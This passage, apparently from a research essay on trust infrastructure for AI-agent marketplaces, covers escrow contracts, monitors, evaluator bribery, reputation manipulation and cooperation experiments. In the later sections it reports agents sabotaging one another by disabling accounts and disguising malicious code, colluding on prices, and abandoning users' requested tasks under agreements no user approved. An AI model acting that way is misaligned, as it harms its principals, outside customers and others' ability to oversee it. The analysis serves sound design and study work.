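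Reid and colleagues treat a platform that introduces its own agents as another participant. They do not analyse operator bias or the advantages that come from running the platform. Suppose the marketplace's owner also sells data-cleaning services. It can see that the buyer accepted 100 euros, offer the same service for 95 next time, and place its own offer at the top of the list. If the buyer complains about the result, the owner judges a complaint against itself.

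Some safeguards require participants to trust the operator more. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic pauses when agents use too much of a shared resource, with the exact thresholds kept secret so that agents cannot exploit them. A competitor then can't tell whether the operator paused trading because of a real danger or because the operator's own agents were losing money.

### Joint ownership

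Competing developers could own and run the institution together. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a version of this idea in which advanced AI systems that cannot read one another's intentions build a far more capable arbitrator to check whether each means to keep its commitments. If several systems of similar ability build it together, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased the arbitrator.

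Leskelä doubts that the arbitrator's benefits would justify the resources it would need. It would need much more computing power than the systems it examined, and it would have to grow as they did. Even then it might fail to understand them, since people have billions of neurons and still cannot fully explain how a worm with 302 neurons works.

The dataset marketplace has an easier task because it only has to check whether a file arrived and whether a payment followed, which doesn't require predicting what the agents intend. The checks must still cost little compared with the 90 euros the two sides gain from the order.

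Joint ownership protects the owners from one another better than it protects outsiders. Three large developers might watch each other closely and still agree to charge a fourth developer higher fees. They might also block any decision against one of their own. Giving smaller developers and customers seats on the governing board would make both harder, although these members would need enough expertise to understand what the operator was doing.

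### Outside audit

An independent auditor can examine a biased operator's rules, logs and secret thresholds without showing them to competitors, so an audit is useful when the operator has good reasons for confidentiality. But the auditor can examine only what it is given access to.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows what such access can look like. Three people worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and OpenAI redacted parts of the resulting report. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed no information important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Readers learn more from this statement than they would from an unexplained redaction, but they cannot check it themselves.

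Rivals would need better terms to rely on a marketplace audit. The participants could write the auditor's access into their agreement, so that the operator could not withdraw it after a dispute. They could share the cost, so that the auditor did not depend on the operator for income. They could also let the auditor choose orders at random and compare the operator's log with the signed records that buyers and sellers keep. If the operator had held back a rival's bid, the rival's own record would show when the bid was sent.

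An audit usually finds favouritism after the affected orders are over, so the operator needs something at stake as well, such as a deposit used to compensate agents that the operator harms.

### Several independent monitors

The participants could instead have several monitors judge each case, and accept the majority's verdict. Suppose three monitors each make a mistake in 10% of cases, independently of one another. A wrong verdict requires at least two of them to be wrong in the same case, which happens with probability

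```
3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028
```

or about 3%. If all three always make the same mistakes, the error rate remains 10%.

Monitors from different companies may be less independent than they seem. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations are likely to use the same few commercial models, and that agents built on the same model share its blind spots. Monitors can also influence one another. In an experiment Reid and colleagues cite, a single persuasive adversary in a debate among agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Monitors should therefore submit their verdicts before seeing one another's.

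The three monitors also need separate evidence. If they all read only the operator's log, a payment missing from it will mislead them all. Each monitor could instead receive signed copies of the messages directly from the agents.

Competing interests are harder to remove than technical errors. If the buyer's developer and the seller's developer each run one of the three monitors, those two monitors may vote for their own sides, leaving the third to decide every dispute. The marketplace could randomly select monitors run by developers with no stake in the order, but an industry with few large developers may not have enough neutral ones.

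Leskelä also suggests a less formal arrangement. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before, A and C can use B to verify their agreements. This relies on existing trust, so it could take less effort than building a central arbitrator. Leskelä offers only a rough sketch of the idea. In a dispute between two rival developers, B would have the power to favour one of them, and its verification would be only as reliable as the weaker of the two relationships.

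## Can escrow and smart contracts replace a trusted operator?

Competing developers could lock the money in a smart contract, a program that releases funds when coded conditions are met, so that no operator controls it. The program runs on a blockchain, where many computers execute the same steps and must agree on the result. If the owner of one computer tried to take the buyer's 100 euros, the other computers would reject the change. A smart contract can therefore replace an operator that holds money, but someone or something else still has to judge the quality of the dataset.

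*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) points out that blockchains are designed to stay available even when some participants try to block a user, but do not by themselves keep data confidential. The seller should therefore send the dataset privately and put only its hash on the blockchain.

With a payment protocol alone, whichever side goes first can end up with nothing in return. Escrow solves this problem. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services. In both tests where the service did the work first and the payment then failed, the service went unpaid. In both tests where the buyer paid first and the service then failed, the buyer was still charged.

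### The dataset order in a smart contract

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard escrow contract for agents on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator, and only the evaluator can approve finished work. In the dataset order, the client is the buyer's agent, the provider is the seller's agent, and the money is a digital token worth 100 euros.

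| Time | Step | State of the job | Who holds the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 9:00 | Buyer's agent creates the job, names the seller and evaluator, and sets expiry for Wednesday noon | Open | Buyer |
| Mon 9:30 | Seller's agent sets the price at 100 euros | Open | Buyer |
| Mon 10:00 | Buyer's agent deposits the price | Funded | Contract |
| Tue 11:00 | Seller's agent submits the file's hash | Submitted | Contract |
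| Tue 15:00 | Evaluator approves | Completed | Seller |

If the evaluator rejects the file, the contract refunds the buyer. If the evaluator has done nothing by Wednesday noon, anyone can trigger the refund. The buyer cannot withdraw the money before then, which protects the seller while it works.

The contract has one expiry time and no separate deadline for delivery. If the file arrives on Tuesday evening, the evaluator has to notice that it is late and reject it. The standard contract also takes no deposit from the seller, so the seller loses nothing by abandoning the job. A designer would have to add the 20-euro deposit.

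An evaluator can hurt the seller by failing to respond. Suppose the seller sends the buyer a good file on Tuesday and the evaluator's server then fails. On Wednesday the buyer recovers its 100 euros and keeps the file, while the seller has lost the 60 euros it spent on cleaning the data. The evaluator could hold the file until approving it, but then both sides would have to trust the evaluator with the data.

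Under the standard, the buyer can also name itself as evaluator. The buyer could then reject a perfect dataset and keep both the file and the money. Crapis and colleagues state that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject arbitrarily, and that their contract offers no arbitration or appeal.

### What happened when researchers tested the escrow

Sun, Xiong and colleagues ran the unmodified escrow contract on a local test blockchain. The seller had to compute a document's hash, which a program can check exactly. They tested each of four documents in ten situations, including bad work, good work and approval after the job had expired, and compared three rules for releasing payment.

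| Rule for releasing payment | Bad work paid | Good work paid | Paid after expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator decides freely | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| The work must pass a fixed test, which only the evaluator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| The work must pass the same test, which the seller can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

The researchers chose situations that would expose failures, so these figures don't estimate how often real evaluators cheat. Adding a test stopped payment for bad work, but good work still went unpaid when the evaluator did not start the test. Letting the seller start the test fixed this second problem, provided the seller's request reached the blockchain before the refund.

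In another experiment, eight language models each hashed eight documents. All 64 hashes were correct, but nine answers were in the wrong format, which the researchers fixed by extracting the hash automatically. They then replaced the correct hashes with incorrect ones. A permissive evaluator still paid for all 64, while the fixed test rejected them all.

A hash has only one correct value, but a dataset can be cleaned well or badly in many ways. If a test checks only for 50,000 rows and no exact duplicates, a seller could pass it by generating 50,000 different rows of nonsense.

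### Three ways to supply the missing facts

A smart contract has no direct access to events outside its blockchain, so a service called an *oracle* supplies it with such facts. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can guarantee which source a piece of data came from, but not that the source was right. For example, a file server whose clock was an hour slow could report through an oracle that a file arrived at 11:00 when it actually arrived at noon, and the contract would act on the wrong time.

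The contract can instead wait for an arbitrator's judgment, or apply a test that both sides agreed on before the order.

| Source of the decision | Who can cheat | Cost of cheating in the dataset order | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Whoever runs the file server or relays its report | The operator's deposit and future business, if anyone can prove the report false | Whether and when a file arrived |
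| Arbitrator | The arbitrator, alone or after a bribe | The arbitrator's deposit and future fees, reduced by the chance of escaping detection | Whether the cleaning was good enough |
| Fixed test | The seller, with a worthless file that passes; whoever wrote the test | Almost nothing if the test is weak | Row counts, duplicates and formats |

*Fetch.ai* (2025), a company's account of its own agent platform, describes a contract that locks a courier's payment of 25 tokens and releases it "upon successful delivery confirmation". Confirming delivery is the hard part, because a smart contract can't observe a parcel. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the courier, customer or tracking service that sends the confirmation.

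Sun, Xiong and colleagues assessed 12 agent systems and standards, including Fetch.ai and ERC-8183. None fully guaranteed that bad work would be refused. Seven offered limited support that depended on extra conditions, and five offered none.

The three methods can also work together. An oracle could report the arrival time, a fixed test could reject files with duplicates, and an arbitrator could hear only the remaining complaints. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement. The seller puts up a stake before starting, and the contract treats the work as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period and posts a bond equal to the stake. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

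Unlike ERC-8183, which favours the buyer when nobody responds, that proposal favours the seller. An absent evaluator can no longer keep the seller from being paid, but a buyer that doesn't open the file in time pays for it even if it is empty.

### Language models as arbitrators

Many agent orders are too small to justify the cost of a human arbitrator, so designers often propose using a language model instead. Sun, Xiong and colleagues gave 14 models 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. Based on those ratings, 48 answers counted as acceptable and 72 as unacceptable.

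The smallest Qwen model tested, Qwen3.5 2B, approved 57 of the 72 unacceptable answers. The stronger Qwen3.6 Plus approved only 16, but withheld approval from 25 of the 48 acceptable ones. GLM-5.3 gave no usable decision in 39 cases, almost always because it reached its output limit before answering. Under ERC-8183, each of those cases would end in a refund, whatever the quality of the work.

Adding a third model to a pair reduced the number of unacceptable answers approved from 17 to 13 when all three had to agree, but more good work went unapproved. When a majority was enough, the number of unacceptable answers approved rose to 34. Better models might do better, and the test used helpfulness ratings as a rough substitute for the terms of a contract.

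The researchers then sent these decisions through the escrow contract, which produced 3,840 settlements. The contract carried out every decision correctly, so whenever it paid for unacceptable work, the error was in the evaluation.

### Deposits for evaluators

An evaluator may also lie on purpose. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists ways to corrupt one. A seller can bribe the evaluator, secretly own it, or flood the candidate pool with evaluators under false names. An attacker can also insert its own evaluator while the assignment is waiting to be added to the blockchain.

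*Staking* means depositing money that the contract can take away after misconduct. Let g be the seller's gain from a false approval, t the number of approvals it needs, and q the chance that each false vote costs its evaluator the deposit. Sun, Xiong and colleagues show that each evaluator's deposit b deters direct bribery if

```
b > g / (t × q)
```

As with a fine, if the chance of punishment is 50%, the deposit must exceed 200 euros to deter a bribe over a 100-euro order. If the contract requires two approvals, each evaluator must deposit more than 100 euros. The formula assumes that the attacker cannot recover a lost deposit and that honest evaluators reject bad work. Each order also needs its own deposit, because otherwise an evaluator could accept bribes on ten orders while risking a single 200-euro deposit.

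The chance of punishment, q, is the weak point. If two experts could reasonably disagree about whether the data is clean, nobody can prove that an approval was dishonest, so q is close to zero and even a very large deposit may not deter a bribe. If the contract punishes false approvals but not false rejections, evaluators also have a reason to reject anything doubtful.

Deposits do little against honest mistakes that several evaluators share. Sun, Xiong and colleagues measure the effect of shared errors with an effective number of evaluators, n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where n is the actual number of evaluators and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0.5, nine evaluators are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

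One developer proposed a staking service in the public discussion of *ERC-8183*. Evaluators would deposit a minimum amount and wait through a warm-up period. The service would then assign them to jobs by a pseudo-random draw that favours larger deposits, so that a client could not choose a friendly evaluator. The developer claims that this makes disposable identities expensive. A later post announced a new version, which was running on a test network and had not yet had an outside audit. It required no deposit, so whether deposits deter anyone was still untested at that point.

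### Ratings that anyone can buy

Crapis and colleagues recommend reputation or staking for valuable jobs. For reputation, they point to ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and publishing ratings of them on a blockchain. It launched in January 2026 and drew more than 170,000 registrations within a few months.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all of its registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May. Only 3%, 4% and 15% of registered agents on the respective blockchains had both a valid description and a declared service. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent.

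The registry does not allow owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, one rating cost a median of 0.27 US cents. One rating was typically enough to raise an agent's average above 90. One rating could also ruin an agent's average, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

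The standard's specification warns against using the plain average and leaves the filtering of reviewers to outside services. Xiong and colleagues tried one filter, which flagged groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. On Base, it flagged 90.6% of reviewers, and removing their ratings left 86.8% of rated agents with no usable rating. The filter could also catch honest reviewers that shared a funder, so these figures may overstate the manipulation, but the price of a rating does not depend on the filter.

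These results undermine the suggestion in Minghui Xu's *The Agent Economy* that agents without money could offer their reputation as collateral, because a good rating for a replacement agent costs less than a cent on Base.

### The claim that agents need to trust only code

Xu argues that a smart contract can be the agreement, the escrow agent and the court at once. In his example, one agent hires another to perform a computation. The contract checks a cryptographic proof of the result and pays, so the two agents need to trust only the code and the blockchain. The argument is convincing for a computation that has such a proof. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) extends the idea to escrow that pays only after software has checked a proof that the agreed conditions hold. Xu concedes that proving actions in the physical world is still an unsolved problem, and that existing oracles depend on people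 or trusted third parties.

The code can be faulty, too. The ERC-8183 standard requires the buyer's agent to state the price it expects when it deposits the money, and the contract must reject the deposit if the price has changed. The sample program published with the standard leaves out this check. Suppose the buyer's agent sends its deposit for a 100-euro job, and the seller's agent raises the price to 1,000 euros just before the deposit takes effect. If the buyer has authorised the contract to withdraw that much, the program locks 1,000 euros.

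The sample program also has an administrator, who can replace the code. The administrator can raise the platform's fee up to 100% if the evaluator's fee is zero, and the program charges the fee in force at approval. An administrator could therefore wait until the seller had delivered and then take the entire payment. Agents still have to trust an operator unless the marketplace removes these powers before launch, in which case nobody could fix a bug.

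A smart contract can run correctly and still enforce the wrong terms. If the parties mean a deadline of noon on Wednesday in Paris but the programmer enters noon in London, the refund becomes available an hour late. A court or marketplace could correct such an obvious mistake, but in ERC-8183 a rejection or refund is final. Reid and colleagues recommend named arbitrators as well as smart contracts.

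Deposits also tie up money. The dataset order could lock the 100-euro price, the seller's 20-euro deposit and 200 euros from the evaluator. At 10% interest a year, locking these 320 euros for two days costs only about 18 cents. Having enough money to lock is harder, since an evaluator that judges 100 such orders at once needs 20,000 euros in deposits. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes another settlement standard for agents, under which the agent doing the work must also post collateral, in addition to the fee that the client locks.

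Some duties do not fit this pattern of deposit and release. If the seller promises to keep a download link working for 30 days, a contract that pays on delivery gives the seller no further reason to keep that promise. The contract could instead hold back part of the payment until day 30. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* raised a similar problem about an agent that opens an investment position and must later close it, and suggested linking two jobs. If the buyer promises never to resell the data, however, no program can watch every place where it might do so. The contract could take the buyer's deposit if someone proved a resale, but it could not recover the copies.

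It is also unclear how often a blockchain is worth using. Allen and colleagues write that its supporters have shown that agents can pay through a blockchain, but still need to show with numbers that it beats centralised payment services.

### Who puts the transactions in order

Computers on a blockchain must agree on the order of transactions as well as their contents. One participant, the *block producer*, chooses which transactions go into each new block and in what order. If it can read transactions while they wait, it can profit from them. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the producer can simulate the outcome and insert its own transaction just before or after somebody else's. Researchers call this profit *maximal extractable value*.

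For example, if an agent is about to place a large order that will raise the price of a token, a block producer can buy first and sell to the agent at the higher price. Auctions have a similar weakness. Suppose the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and the bids are 100 and 70 euros. An auctioneer that reads both can add a false bid of 99, making the winner pay 29 euros more even though the auction program follows its rules.

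Sun, Stephenson and colleagues warn that researchers in cooperative AI often assume a trustworthy mediator, but on blockchains the participants who carry out the commitments have sought profit for themselves. Their account of the failures is more credible because they favour these systems. Their employers included the blockchain organisations Flashbots and the Ethereum Foundation and the investment firm Pantera Capital.

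A mediator can also take bribes without leaving proof. In one example, two cars approach a junction and a mediator draws a random signal that tells each what to do. A driver earns 4.3 points on average by following honest signals, but 7 if the mediator always sends it through first. The driver could pay the mediator about 2 points each time and still earn more than it would from honest signals. A single favourable signal doesn't prove bribery, because an honest draw could have produced it. A random draw of evaluators has the same weakness if the person running it can influence the result.

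Many systems rely on detecting and punishing misbehaviour because cryptographic proofs are slow to produce. In 2023, proving that a small neural network had run correctly took 10 to 20 times as long as running it. But a fixed penalty does not deter misbehaviour when the possible gain is far larger, and Sun, Stephenson and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that caused a $20 million loss.

A seller may also be able to change a language-model agent's bid by rewording an offer. Sun, Xiong and colleagues consider an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid and a persuasive message raises every bid by the same amount. If that amount is 10 euros, the same bidder wins but pays 10 euros more. The blockchain records each bid correctly, since the manipulation happened before the agents submitted their bids.

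The dataset order is most vulnerable at noon on Wednesday. If the evaluator's approval and the buyer's refund request are both waiting then, whichever enters the blockchain first decides who gets the 100 euros. The buyer could offer the block producer 20 euros to put the refund first. The parties can reduce this risk by setting the expiry several days after delivery, so that the buyer would have to keep the approval off the blockchain for days instead of moments.

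## Do enforceable agreements change how language-model agents behave?

In simple games, language-model agents that otherwise exploit one another mostly cooperate once they can sign a contract that software enforces. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with three other ways of encouraging cooperation, using more than 50,000 decisions from six models.

The models came from four developers: Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o), Google (Gemini 3 Flash, with and without step-by-step reasoning) and Alibaba (Qwen3-30B). Each model played every other model and a copy of itself, three times per combination, except in the reputation games, where partners changed every round. A two-player game has 36 possible pairings, counting who takes which role, and 26 of them join models from different developers. Tewolde and colleagues plot the payoffs of each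 pairing, but their averages mix pairings within and between developers, so they can't show whether agents treat a rival developer's model differently.

The researchers told each agent to earn as many points as it could for itself. They called the actions A0 and A1 so that agents would not react to a word like "cooperate". In one published transcript, Gemini still recognised the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs.

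### The games and the four arrangements

| Game | How an agent can help | Why it is tempted not to |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | It gives up 1 point so that the other agent gains 2 | It keeps the point whatever the other agent does |
| Public goods | It puts 1 point into a pool, which grows by half and is split among three agents | It gets back only half of what it put in |
| Traveller's dilemma | It names a high number from 2 to 5; if both agents name the same number, each earns that many points | The agent with the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2 |
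| Trust game | The first agent invests, and the second shares the proceeds | The second earns more by keeping everything, so the first does better not to invest |

In each game, selfish agents end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues added a fifth game, the stag hunt, which poses a milder problem. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch something smaller alone. Neither gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, so each has reason to cooperate if they expect the other to.

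With repetition, an agent kept the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and could look up the last three rounds. With reputation, it met a new partner every round and could look up that partner's recent games. A longer version of the record also covered the partner's earlier partners and their partners.

A mediator is a third party that plays for any agent that delegates its decision, following a rule that all the agents know in advance. For example, it might cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does. An agent that delegates to this mediator cannot be exploited, because the mediator cooperates only when it also controls the other agent's move.

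A contract attaches a payment to each action, for example "whoever defects pays 2 points to the other", and takes effect only if every agent signs. Each agent designed and proposed a mediator or contract, all of them voted, and they then played with the winning proposal.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can, in theory, lead selfish agents to cooperate. The full proof for reputation requires an unlimited record, but the agents saw only three rounds, for which a weaker result holds. All the agents may also still defect under any of the arrangements, so an experiment is needed to show which outcome language models reach. With contracts, for example, each agent might refuse to sign because it expects the others to refuse.

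### Contracts worked best on average

On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average under selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
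| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, long record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without any arrangement, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost all the time. Contracts made the largest difference in the public goods game, where an agent has to rely on two others at once. In the trust game, repetition, which involved no enforcement, did better than contracts. Contracts were the least helpful arrangement in the stag hunt, where they raised the average payoff from 3.67 to 4.33 out of a possible 5, while the short reputation record raised it to 4.96.

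The last column comes from a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares, and those that earn more gain share over 1,000 steps. With no arrangement, GPT-4o disappears because the others exploit it, and so does cooperation. With contracts, mediators or repetition, the agents that undermine cooperation lose share instead. No model learns in this simulation, so the near-perfect scores come from a change in the mix of models. Real companies also choose models for reasons such as price, and may spend years using a model that negotiates poorly.

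Mediators scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even when delegating was the better choice. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The models apparently found it easier to sign a contract. The contracts varied in quality. In the public goods game, 94% of those proposed left no agent with a reason to defect, whatever the others did, but in the trust game most models proposed such contracts only 50% to 67% of the time. Because the agents voted on the proposals, they often needed only one good one.

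An enforced contract can raise the group's total and still leave one signer worse off. Both versions of Gemini scored above 1 with contracts, which means they earned more than they would have if everyone had cooperated. The extra points came from other agents through the payments. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point each agent gets when nobody contributes. That average varied widely across three repetitions, so it is weak evidence about Claude in particular.

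The poor results for reputation cast doubt on bad ratings as a sanction. In the reputation games, agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Agents also cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. Tewolde, the lead researcher, suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that a contract spells out the changed incentives, whereas a record has to be interpreted. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies to these particular versions. A reputation system might do better if the agents first agreed on what counts as good conduct.

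### When the payment may not arrive

Contracts in CoopEval are always enforced, because the game software records what each agent did and transfers the points immediately. No agent can dispute the record, run out of points or leave after signing. A real marketplace can only approach this, for example by taking deposits and requiring lasting identities. The scores therefore show how agents behave when enforcement is certain, and they may be higher than agents would achieve in a marketplace where it is not.

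Suppose a defector in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma owes a cooperator 2 points, and the institution collects the payment with probability q. The table shows one agent's expected points, calculated from CoopEval's payoffs, not measured in its experiments.

| | The other agent cooperates | The other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 + 2q |
| Defect | 3 − 2q | 1 |

If the institution always collects, q is 1. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other agent does. With uncertain collection, cooperating is better against a cooperator if

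```
2 > 3 − 2q,   so   q > 1/2
```

and better against a defector if

```
2q > 1,   so   q > 1/2
```

Both conditions give the same threshold. If the institution collects 80% of payments, defecting against a cooperator earns an average of 1.4 points, compared with 2 for cooperating. If it collects 40%, defecting earns 2.2 and is again the better choice. A larger payment makes up for a lower chance of collection, so with a payment of 4 points, the threshold falls to 25%.

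An agent acts on what it believes about q. If the marketplace claims to enforce every contract but collects only 40% of payments, an agent that trusts the claim will cooperate. Against a better-informed agent that defects, it will average 0.8 points instead of the 2 it expected, and it would have done better to defect.

The institution may also be able to collect from only one side, for example if agent A has a deposit but agent B has no money and never pays. The contract then no longer gives either agent a choice that is best whatever the other does. In the game's only equilibrium, each agent cooperates half the time. A averages 1 point, the same as if both defected without a contract. B averages 2, so B gets the whole benefit of the contract. An agent therefore has good reason to check what the other side can forfeit before signing.

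Enforcement can also fail because the judge gets the facts wrong. In one experiment with Claude models in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent could have found the liar by comparing the reports, but nobody told it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. A language-model judge in a dispute between a buyer and a seller would face a similar problem, although it would know that one side may be lying.

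In the other experiment, four agents discussed a decision and voted. Each held some evidence that the others lacked, and the evidence they all shared favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A marketplace that splits evidence among several monitors should therefore make sure that somebody reads all of it, because otherwise a majority may outvote the one monitor that received the decisive message.

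### Agents that talk but cannot bind themselves

Agents can fail to keep promises for reasons other than weak enforcement. The agents tested by Wei and colleagues dropped promises, or carried out cancelled ones, because they misjudged who could release them from a promise, and they gained nothing by it. In August 2026, Anthropic described experiments in which agents did have competing goals and could talk, but no institution held them to what they said. The agents were all instances of Claude, so these experiments cannot show how agents from rival developers would behave. Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to differ more from one another.

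In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to conformity, since copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. The company does not report the number of runs, so the result is better treated as an anecdote.

Another experiment gave agents a job queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the queue with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. A simple form of prevention would probably have helped, such as the query budget that Minsky and Ungureanu's controllers enforce.

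In the most detailed experiment, Anthropic told three agents, all copies of the same model, to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing their work on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

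Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. Mythos 5 ended 98% of its episodes in a truce, whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some episodes with the stronger models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Each agent had enough access to remove the others, so peace depended on the agents choosing to keep it.

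In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled who would control a project by testing whose version of the program performed best. The agent writing in Rust, a language known for speed, proposed a seemingly neutral test that it privately expected to win. It won, and the losers handed over the project even though nobody could have forced them to. This shows that language-model agents will sometimes keep an agreement without enforcement.

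The agents' users might have been less satisfied, because each had asked for the program in a particular language and two of the agents gave up that task under an agreement no user had approved. An agent that keeps its promises is a good trading partner, but its principal also needs it to make only promises it has the authority to make. If the marketplace had enforced the agreement, the two users would have had more trouble reversing it.

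### When outsiders bear the cost

In the cases so far, a breach has hurt a party to the agreement, who had a reason to complain. Agents may also owe a duty to outsiders, such as competing sellers' duty not to fix prices. If all the sellers break this duty together, they all earn more and none of them complains.

Anthropic found that Claude agents readily collude on prices. Three to eight agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board.

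The Cournot market study in *Institutional AI* tested whether rules can change how language-model agents behave. In a Cournot market, a standard economic model, firms choose how much to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make up to 100 units a round, divided between two products. They could not message each other, but each could study the market's history and keep notes. The easiest way to collude was for each firm to take over one product and leave the other to its rival.

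The researchers used GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google and Grok-4 Fast from xAI. They formed three pairs of identical models and three pairs of models from different developers. Each pair played 15 runs under each of three sets of rules, for 90 runs per set.

Under the first set, the agents were told only to maximise profit. Under the second, they were also given a written prohibition on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. They were told that someone might monitor their decisions, but were not told of any penalty.

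The third set added an institution. A monitoring program, which used fixed formulas and no language model, checked for signs such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing output in step. Another program imposed the penalties. A firm first received a warning, and repeated violations led to fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. The last step was a temporary suspension from all production. Two rounds of good conduct could earn a credit that reduced the fine. Each round, both firms received a notice about their own status and their rival's.

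The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). They compared each run with the outcome expected from two competing firms with the same costs, so a firm that simply favoured its cheaper product did not count as colluding.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitored sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Pairs of identical models | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
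| Pairs from different developers | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made little difference overall. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it, averaging 3.60 compared with 2.93 without it. Monitored sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. Agents from different developers colluded about as much as identical agents, so a marketplace cannot rely on rivalry between developers to protect its customers.

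The sanctions did not deter all violations. Across the 90 runs, the institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, acting at least once in 81 runs. Almost a quarter of the runs still showed strong or severe collusion. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid more than $3,000 in fines and still had no recent record of good conduct. The agents seem to have changed their behavior after a penalty more often than they avoided one.

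It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices told the firms to diversify across both products, and the collusion score measures how little they diversify. Some agents may have followed this advice without calculating what a fine would cost them. A fairer test would give a fourth group the same notices without the penalties.

The monitoring program and the collusion score both relied on market concentration and specialisation, so firms might also have satisfied both measures and kept prices high by each making a little less of everything. Total profit was 16% lower than with no rules, but fines account for some of the drop, so the figure doesn't show how much customers saved. The researchers acknowledge that firms may learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

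The institution in the study also had unusually good conditions. It had perfect data on output and sales, and it could take fines directly out of profits. Neither firm could return under a new name. The researchers had tuned the penalties in earlier runs of the same market, then fixed them and collected new runs for the comparison. A real operator would have less information and fewer chances to test penalties beforehand.

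In the dataset marketplace, the operator might not want to stop collusion. If it earns a 5% commission and collusion raises the price of an order from 100 to 140 euros, its earnings on that order rise from 5 to 7 euros. Buyers would need a way to check the operator's monitoring, because they see the higher price but not how the sellers arrived at it.

### Contracts that enforce collusion

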